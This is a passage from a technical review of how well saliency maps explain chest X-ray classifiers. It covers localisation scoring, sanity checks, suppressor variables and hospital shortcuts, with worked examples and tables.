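Qiu knew of no earlier chest X-ray study with a position null, but the average outline that Arun and colleagues used served a similar purpose, and most of the saliency methods they tested failed to beat it. The same problem arises when eye tracking replaces outlines. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) scored maps against where five radiologists looked on each X-ray. The standard measures mostly reflected whether a map highlighted the lungs. The researchers then corrected for the average gaze pattern, so that a map scored higher only if it marked places that had drawn more attention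 than usual.

### Radiologists on the same test

Radiologists can beat position nulls, which would be of little use if nobody could. On CheXlocalize, Qiu treated the outlines of the three comparison radiologists as predictions and scored them against those of the two reference radiologists. The three beat the null on four to seven of the seven or eight findings counted, while CAM and Grad-CAM beat it on two or three on the same collection.

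The range is wide because the result depends on how the test is set up. By IoU, the radiologists scored higher on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the two groups, so that the reference outlines became the predictions, the count fell to four of eight. The three radiologists drew tighter outlines, with a median area 68% of the reference, and a smaller box has less accidental overlap when it is moved. The comparison also favours the radiologists a little, because it includes only the 1,294 cases in which both groups marked the finding.

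So the test is passable, and the maps' failures on it can't all come from the difficulty of the task.

### The size of the box

Software usually turns a map into a box by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1, keeping every pixel above a cut-off and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected area. With the conventional cut-off of 0.5, the median CAM box on ChestX-ray14 had 5.92 times the area of the expert's box.

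A box that large cannot score well on IoU. Let the expert's box have area $A$ and the predicted box area $\rho A$, with $\rho$ greater than 1. The best possible position is one where the predicted box contains the expert's box completely. The shared area is then $A$ and the total area is $\rho A$, so

$$\text{IoU}\le\frac{A}{\rho A}=\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

When the map's box is 5.92 times as large as the expert's ($\rho=5.92$), their IoU can be at most 0.17. A map centred exactly on the disease would then pass a test that requires an IoU of 0.1 and fail one that requires 0.25. The expert's box covers 8.2% of the image, so the map's box covers nearly half of it and will often contain the disease by chance.

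Dividing the shared area by the area of the predicted box alone, as in the table above, creates the opposite bias, because a tiny box anywhere inside an enlarged heart gets a perfect score. Qiu therefore used that measure only to compare boxes of equal size and used IoU to compare methods.

Raising the cut-off shrinks the box without changing the map or the classifier. These are the shares of all 984 boxes that reached each level of IoU:

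| Method and cut-off | Median size relative to the expert's box | IoU of at least 0.1 | At least 0.25 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 0.50 | 5.92 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| CAM, 0.70 | 2.09 | 58.8% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| CAM, 0.75 | 1.45 | 58.6% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 2.80 | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.65 | 1.36 | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, Grad-CAM beats CAM by about four percentage points on the lenient test. Raising CAM's cut-off to 0.7 puts CAM ahead on that test but halves its success rate on the strict one. A box can only reach an IoU of 0.5 if its area is between half and twice that of the expert's box. The successes at the lower cut-off therefore probably come mostly from large findings, such as enlarged hearts, which a large box happens to fit.

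No way of picking the cut-off is neutral. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that the best value varies with the network and the dataset. Choosing it using the true boxes overstates performance, and automatic rules tend to understate it. Still, the choice can have little effect on a conclusion. In the seven-method comparison with radiologists, results did not differ significantly between an automatic cut-off and one tuned on separate images.

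### Coarse maps and small lesions

Resolution sets another limit. Suppose a network reduces a 320-pixel-wide X-ray to a map of 10 by 10 cells, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres across, a 1-centimetre nodule is 8 pixels wide and takes up a sixteenth of one cell.

In the best case, the classifier relies only on the nodule and the saliency map highlights only the one correct cell. A box around that cell still has an IoU of 64/1,024, or 0.06, so it fails even the lenient test.

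The hit rate needs no cut-off, but it has the same problem. When software stretches the map smoothly over the image, the highest point lies at the centre of the brightest cell. If the nodule is a square that can lie anywhere within the cell, it covers the centre in a third of its possible positions in each direction, or a ninth overall. A map as good as its resolution allows would therefore miss eight such nodules in nine.

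Real maps follow this pattern. *Region Proposals for Saliency Map Refinement for Weakly-supervised Disease Localisation and Classification* (2020) reports that boxes from a saliency map worked well for enlarged hearts, the largest finding in ChestX-ray14, but tended to extend past the edges of smaller targets. The paper attributes this to the low resolution of the network's feature maps.

### When the outline is the wrong target

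Localisation scores use an expert's outline as the correct answer, but experts disagree about where a disease begins and ends. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), a collection of paired X-rays taken at different times, radiologists' boxes for the same finding had a mean IoU of about 0.43. Agreement was highest for enlarged hearts, at about 0.70, and fell to about 0.31 for pneumothorax on the later X-rays. Only 39% of matched boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, so a map that exactly reproduced one radiologist's box would score below 0.5 against the other's about 60% of the time.

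*CheXthought* (2026) found closer agreement, with a mean IoU of 0.60 over 56,248 pairs of annotations and a median of 0.60 for pneumothorax. The two collections are hard to compare, because *CheXthought*'s annotators marked the areas they attended to while reasoning about an X-ray, and most of the pairs involved support devices. More experienced annotators didn't agree more closely, with a median IoU of 0.630 among doctors in their second year of specialist training and 0.602 among senior staff.

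Radiologists also disagree about whether a disease is present at all. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) measured agreement on image labels with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists independently judged 500 cases from the CheXpert test set. All five saw atelectasis in 32 cases and all five ruled it out in 200, but they were not unanimous on the other 268. The radiologists who outlined the CheXlocalize images already knew which findings to mark, so their agreement with each other doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

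The ChestX-ray14 boxes had no second reader. Wang and colleagues gave a radiologist an image and the disease keyword from its report, and the radiologist boxed only that disease. *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021) reports that some of the boxes for effusion, infiltration and pneumonia are rough and enclose a lot of unrelated tissue. It also reports that a senior radiologist found pneumonia that had no box. A map would lose points for outlining disease more tightly than a rough box does, or for marking disease that was never boxed. The paper raises these faults to explain its own method's low scores, so there was a motive to look for them, but the rough boxes are visible in its examples.

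Errors in the training labels can change what the classifier learns. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label, using two standards. The lenient standard accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and the stricter one was closer to clinical practice.

| Label | Correct, lenient standard | Correct, stricter standard | Text-mining check by Wang and colleagues |
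|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not checked |

Wang and colleagues compared their software's output with human annotations of reports from another collection, not with the images. Even perfect text mining would leave errors, as Oakden-Rayner points out, because radiologists don't write down everything that is visible and may just write "no change". A single radiologist did the review, so some of the apparent errors may be ordinary disagreement between readers.

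Ordinary disagreement can't explain the errors in the emphysema label, however. Emphysema of the lung is a disease that destroys the air sacs, but 86% of the images with this label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had matched the word "emphysema" without distinguishing the two conditions. A classifier that learned this label well would rely on air under the skin, and a faithful map would highlight it. That map would count as a miss when compared with an outline of diseased lung, even though the saliency method had worked and the classifier had learned the labels it was given.

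*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example from MIMIC-CXR, another large collection, in which the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but the labelling software recorded pneumonia. An expert would have nothing to outline in such an image. Two radiologists who checked samples from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with many of the labels.

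Some real signs of disease also lie outside a correct outline. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly because the fine markings of normal lung stop short of the chest wall. To detect that these markings are missing, a classifier may need to compare the empty band with the normal lung beside it, which the outline excludes. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a classifier could have good reason to rely on the ribs at either side. In both cases, a map that accurately showed the classifier's sound reasoning would score lower because it highlighted areas outside the outline.

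### Better overlap, lower faithfulness

A map's overlap with an outline may not measure how well the map explains a classifier. When Qiu tested a new method, PACE, the overlap and the quality of the explanation changed in opposite directions.

PACE multiplies the classifier's CAM map by a second map, which comes from a separate network trained on X-rays without disease labels. The second map shows how much each patch of a new X-ray differs from the most similar patch at the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The product is high where the classifier has evidence for the disease and the tissue also looks unusual.

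On ChestX-ray14, 63.6% of PACE's boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, compared with 52.7% for CAM and 56.9% for Grad-CAM at the same cut-off. PACE also beat its position null on six of the seven findings by this measure. Part of PACE's lead came from its smaller boxes. When Qiu adjusted the cut-offs so that the boxes were about the same size, the lead shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 5.0 over CAM and from 6.7 to 5.8 over Grad-CAM.

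The gain also depends on the rule for drawing the box. The usual rule boxes the largest connected bright area. Qiu also tried boxing the area that contains the map's highest point, and boxing everything above the cut-off. CAM's success rate varied by 2.1 points across the three rules and Grad-CAM's by 1.2. PACE's fell from 63.6% to 42.0% with one alternative and 44.0% with the other, well below both older methods. Multiplying two maps tends to leave several separate bright patches, so the choice of patch matters much more. Across thirteen kinds of map, those with more scattered patches were more sensitive to the rule (rank correlation 0.90), although many of the thirteen shared components.

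Qiu made the main design choices for PACE on the same 984 boxes used to score it, because ChestX-ray14 has no others for tuning. On CheXlocalize, with the same settings, PACE scored 4.2 points higher than Grad-CAM but 5.6 points lower than CAM on the lenient test.

Qiu measured faithfulness by occlusion, covering each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's average brightness and recording how the classifier's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.223 for CAM, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. PACE came last on all three network architectures and again on CheXlocalize. All the correlations are low, and a different measure, which deletes the highest-scoring areas step by step, did not rank the methods consistently across architectures. But PACE's last place under occlusion is expected, since half of its information comes from a network that plays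 no part in the classifier's prediction.

Qiu concludes that PACE can help a reader find the disease, but that CAM is the better guide to why the classifier predicted it. Averaged over the eight findings, the second network's map alone passed the test at an IoU of 0.1 on 50.4% of boxes, and CAM passed on 48.4%. The second network's map does not depend on the classifier, so its score cannot be evidence of what the classifier relies on.

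## What shows that saliency methods can misreport a classifier?

Researchers can test a saliency method without an outline of the disease by changing the classifier and checking whether the map changes too. Some methods produce nearly the same map even after random numbers replace much of what the network learned. Other evidence comes from mathematics and from X-rays altered to make the map misleading. But we would also expect some of this evidence if the map reported the classifier correctly.

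### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A researcher makes a saliency map for an image using a trained network, then replaces the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values and makes a new map for the same image. The researcher repeats this one layer further down each time until no learned weights remain, comparing each new map with the original. A variant randomises only one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

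A map that survives all this can't help anyone find out what the network learned, because the network no longer contains it.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a network that classifies photographs and on smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not, no matter how many layers were randomized.

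The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. In the photograph of a bird, the bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when the scores kept their signs, but not when the signs were ignored. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline value, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random. A reader who sees only the size of the scores, and not their signs, could mistake such a map for an explanation of the classifier. Grad-CAM's result isn't clear-cut either. Measured by structural similarity, its maps of photographs were among those that changed least, along with guided backpropagation's.

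The label-randomisation test changes the training data instead. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of digits with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of those labels. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both networks, those maps cannot explain how an image relates to its label, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit.

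Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. A network with a single convolutional layer shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units in the surrounding 3 by 3 area are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient changes only where the image does. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random. Ribs, chest tubes and the border of the heart all have sharp edges, so a map of this kind could look anatomically sensible on a chest X-ray. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that maps highlighted a watermark mainly because it was conspicuous, whether or not it predicted the label.

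Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, at least for the kind of network and image tested. Passing shows only that the map changes when the network does, and the map could be wrong both before and after the change.

### Can a good method fail, or a useless one pass?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be correct.

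Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while the random network's maps marked both pictures. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did as well on these tasks as the plain gradient. The evidence for these results is example maps. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a map should depend on the classifier, but they conclude that the original test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

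Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score. Part of the reason is the formula for structural similarity, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.8 get 0.80. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero and get 0.005, which the test reads as great sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to noise.

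Randomising the weights near the output also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers ignore an area of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the early layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group will outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one in at most about 6% of random draws. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change the output, in which case a map that barely changes is correct.

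Binder and colleagues tested faithfulness by occlusion, and guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, one at a time, with blurred copies. The classifier's output fell faster when guided backpropagation was used to pick the patches. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like guided backpropagation, tends to fail the weight-randomisation test, so they had a stake in the argument. They also concede that occlusion is imperfect. They recommend using the weight-randomisation test only to find out whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank methods by how much the map changes.

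*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describe two later variants meant to repair the measurement. One averages over noisy samples to reduce noise in the score. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps with each other. Neither variant can show that the trained network's map is right.

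In medical imaging, the results depend on the setup. Guided backpropagation failed on photographs but passed on both chest X-ray collections in the comparison of eight methods with an average outline. The plain gradient passed on photographs, but *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) found that its maps of pneumonia X-rays hardly got worse when the weights or labels were random, whereas Grad-CAM's maps did get worse.

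### Why some methods ignore the last layers

The failure has a mathematical explanation for one family of methods. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that pass the output score back to the image layer by layer, using special rules in place of the ordinary gradient. The best known of these methods is layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers have used to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

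In a common version, each unit divides its score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions, ignoring negative contributions. For example, a hypothetical network might have two units in every layer. The first unit always passes 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. We can run this calculation once with the entire score on the first output, say pneumonia, and once with the entire score on the second, say pneumothorax.

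| Layers passed | Share on the first unit, starting from pneumonia | Share on the first unit, starting from pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the map is almost the same whichever disease it was supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens in any long chain of layers whose rules involve no negative numbers. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, so the signal sent back from the last layers, including the one that makes the final decision between classes, affects only the overall strength of the map.

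Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on two large networks for photographs, using 200 images. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Among the methods with modified rules, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its rules let positive and negative scores influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged as well.

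Guided backpropagation also ignores the last layers, in its case because it discards negative gradients at every step. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the method's maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. The bug probably explains much of the disagreement about the method. Because guided backpropagation does respond to the early layers, it can pass a test that compares a trained network with an entirely random one and still fail a test that randomises only the last layers.

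Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because "it is easy to blame the network for unreasonable explanations". The fault may also be harmless in some uses, such as when a disease affects the whole brain and local texture is enough to predict it, because the early layers may then contain all the relevant information. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the methods by arguing that their maps represent the information a network takes from the image and should not be read as scores for each pixel.

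The proof doesn't apply to the gradient, integrated gradients, CAM, Grad-CAM, SHAP or occlusion. It therefore can't explain most of the misses on medical images, many of which occur in Grad-CAM maps.

### What lies behind one cell of a CAM map

CAM and Grad-CAM use the last layer directly, so they can't lose its information while tracing back through earlier layers. But CAM's breakdown of the class score is exact only at that layer, and each cell there draws on far more of the X-ray than the area it covers.

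The last layers of a typical network operate on a 7 by 7 grid and compute each cell from the 3 by 3 block around it. A cell depends on an area 3 cells wide after one such layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, so after three layers the central cell depends on the entire grid and hence on the entire X-ray. Earlier layers have already mixed neighbouring pixels, so the true reach is wider still. Sixt and colleagues also note that a few 3 by 3 layers on a grid of this size give each cell a dense view of the image.

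A high value over the lower right lung may therefore come from trapped air there, a chest tube some distance away, or both, and the map would be the same in each case.

Even when a cell's value can depend on a wide area of the image, the network may give most weight to the pixels directly beneath it, in which case the usual reading of the map is roughly right. But the map cannot confirm this, and neither can a weight-randomisation test, because random weights would change the cell's value wherever the evidence came from.

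### Changing the X-ray so that map and prediction come apart

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made tiny changes to the images without changing the classifier. They trained two networks to detect five findings on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and XRAI, on 202 images.

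In one experiment, software searched for pixel changes that would reverse the prediction but leave the map unchanged. In the other, it searched for changes that would keep the prediction but shift the map towards a square in the top right corner. The table gives the range across both networks and all seven methods. Structural similarity is 1 for identical maps.

| | Prediction reversed, map kept | Map moved, prediction kept |
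|---|---|---|
| AUROC before | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUROC after | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the original map | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| Similarity to the square | not applicable | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| Highest correlation between changes in prediction and map | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted similar areas. Grad-CAM's maps were the hardest to shift into the corner, and their similarity to the square was 0.65 on both networks. Experiments on brain MRI led to similar conclusions.

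Zhang and colleagues also tested a company's research prototype without access to its workings, using altered X-rays they had designed against three networks of their own. The prototype's average AUROC fell by 8.6%, and its maps kept a similarity of more than 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because a small change in the map is largely consistent with a modest fall in AUROC.

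Two radiologists tried to pick out the altered X-ray in 270 pairs of original and altered images. One was right in 44.8% of pairs and the other in 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see and suggest that the more experienced radiologist was better at spotting them. But guessing would give 50%, and 23.3% is too far below that to be chance. That radiologist may have noticed a real difference and mistaken the altered image for the original, which would mean the changes were visible.

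A saliency method can be working correctly even if its map stays the same when the prediction reverses. In the invented CAM example, values of −2, 2, 0 and 6 averaged 1.5 and, with a bias of −0.5, gave a probability of 0.73. If a change to the image shrinks all four values to a tenth, the average becomes 0.15, the class score −0.35 and the probability 0.41, so the classifier now predicts that the disease is absent. Software that rescales each map to the same range of colours would display the same picture, because rescaling removes information about overall strength. The picture would still be correct about the relative contributions of the four areas, which haven't changed. The measure that Zhang and colleagues used for their correlations compares distributions, so it too takes little account of overall strength.

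The maps that were moved into the corner are harder to defend as accurate. The more likely explanation is that a map can change a lot while what drives the prediction changes little. The classifier could in principle have begun to rely on the corner of the altered X-ray while reaching the same prediction, and covering the corner would show whether it had. Sixt and colleagues cite a related result by Viering and colleagues, who could make Grad-CAM produce any map they chose by slightly modifying the network's architecture.

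These experiments all produced the failures deliberately. A patient's X-ray does not contain pixel changes that software has optimised to distort a saliency map, so the experiments prove that a map can fail to reflect a classifier's prediction but do not show how often this happens in a hospital.

### A healthy region that the classifier needs

A map can also mark healthy tissue because a sound classifier uses it. Suppose that $x_1$ is the brightness of a suspicious patch in one lung and $x_2$ the brightness of the matching patch in the healthy lung, both relative to an average. The disease brightens only the suspicious patch, but the exposure of the image varies from patient to patient and affects both patches equally. Write $z=1$ for a diseased patient, $z=-1$ for a healthy one and $\eta$ for the variation in exposure, which has nothing to do with the disease. Then

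$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=z.$$

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses this same example, without the lungs. The best classifier computes $x_1-x_2$ and is always right. A classifier that had only $x_2$ could do no better than guess whether the disease is present. Yet $x_2$ has as large a weight as $x_1$, because subtracting it removes the noise from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

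With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its value.

| Patient | Exposure $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B, diseased | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Patients B and C have identical suspicious patches and differ only in the healthy lung. For patient B, the map assigns the entire score to the healthy lung. A radiologist would outline the other lung, so the map counts as a miss even though the classifier is perfect.

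Wilming and colleagues also work out the case in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. With standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$, the best weights are in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the noise is uncorrelated, the healthy patch gets no weight. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in the paper's figures, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the healthy patch's weight to the other patch's is −1.01. The feature that carries no information about the disease then has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the one that does.

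In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure of the saliency methods. They argue that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the disease. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several others break this rule. The usual test of faithfulness, which deletes a feature and measures how much worse the prediction gets, also breaks it. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

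The mistake could be harmful in radiology, because a map doesn't show whether a highlighted area is a suppressor or a shortcut. Making a classifier ignore a chest tube may help it in a hospital where the tubes are rarer, but making it ignore the healthy lung would make it less accurate. In the example above, if the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.8, a classifier restricted to $x_1$ is right about 87% of the time instead of always.

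One can also argue that the method made no error. If someone edits only the healthy patch, raising $x_2$ by 0.5, the classifier's output falls by 0.5. The classifier therefore relies on $x_2$, and a map that left that patch blank would be unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a similar view of such failures in general, tracing each one to a question the method was not designed to answer.

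Haufe and colleagues reply that, in reality, a different exposure would change both patches together and leave the output the same, so they question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ at all. Editing one patch by itself creates an X-ray that could never have come out of the machine. But it does show how the classifier computes its output, while the effect of changing the exposure depends on both the classifier and how exposure alters the patches.

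No map can show both which features are associated with the disease and which ones the output depends on, because $x_2$ must score zero in the first case and something other than zero in the second. Wilming and colleagues describe a method called the linear activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the output. The score for $x_2$ is then the covariance of $\eta$ with $z$, which is zero because the two are unrelated. The resulting map would match the radiologist's outline but would not show that the classifier depends on the other lung.

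The second reading is more useful for deciding whether the method or the classifier caused a miss, because faithfulness concerns the classifier's output. It is not known how often suppressors affect the maps of real scans. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. A plausible place to look for it is in findings that a classifier can detect by comparing the left and right lung.

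### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a further limit on integrated gradients and SHAP. This limit follows from completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and its baseline value.

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score. If the output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at the patient's value of 2, the score must be 1. One classifier's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and still be rising at 2. Another's might climb to 1.5 when the feature reaches 1.5, then fall back to 1. Both classifiers have the same score, even though a slight increase in the patient's value would raise the first one's output and lower the second's.

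The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions. The method must be complete. It must also be linear, meaning that its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. And the possible models must include ones that behave one way near the patient's image and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. Then no rule that uses the scores to infer how the output responds to small changes in a feature is guaranteed to beat guessing. For any such rule, the worst-case chance of detecting an effect when there is one and the worst-case chance of reporting no effect when there is none add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss.

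The theorem concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often integrated gradients or SHAP misleads on an ordinary chest X-ray classifier. It also may not hold for a restricted class of models. For a linear model with a known baseline, for example, the scores do show how the output responds to any feature whose value differs from the baseline. The plain gradient is not complete, and it directly describes the effect of small changes but gives little information about large ones. Grad-CAM isn't complete either, because it discards negative values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Grad-CAM, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM does any better.

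The theorem also leaves room for testing the classifier directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question. For instance, a researcher can test whether a prediction of pneumothorax depends on a chest tube by removing the tube from the image and checking whether the prediction changes.

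## What shows that classifiers can predict a disease without looking at it?

Researchers can test whether a classifier needs to see the disease by comparing its performance across hospitals and patient groups, or by removing the diseased region from the images and checking whether a classifier still gets the diagnosis right. Neither test requires a saliency map. Studies of both kinds have found classifiers that get much of their accuracy from shortcuts, such as the markers that hospitals place on X-rays. A faithful map of such a classifier would often miss the disease. But some classifiers did much worse without the diseased region, and some of the useful information outside it is medically sound.

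### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks like CheXNet on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH Clinical Center, the source of ChestX-ray14. They held out X-rays from a third group of hospitals, in Indiana, as an external test. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

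With rates this different, a classifier can do well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays just by recognising the hospital. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of the other X-rays that do. A pneumonia case outranks another X-ray with probability $a(1-b)$, and ties count as half, so

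$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

In the mixed test set, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which uses only where the image came from.

A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the mixture but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. But this pattern doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. A network trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the mixture (0.862) than on either hospital separately (0.802 and 0.717). This training included no NIH X-rays, so the network couldn't have learned from it that pneumonia was rarer there. It may have responded to signs of how ill the patients were, since many at Mount Sinai were too unstable to travel to the radiology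 department.

Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
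| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but the gain didn't carry over to X-rays from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. This is good evidence that networks learn to use the hospital when it helps them predict the label. It is less certain how much worse they became in Indiana, because the Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases.

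A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Technicians at each hospital place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the markers differ in style. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a classifier built for a single hospital could use the type of machine as a shortcut. The visual evidence for such a shortcut may be spread over the whole image, leaving no particular location for a saliency map to mark.

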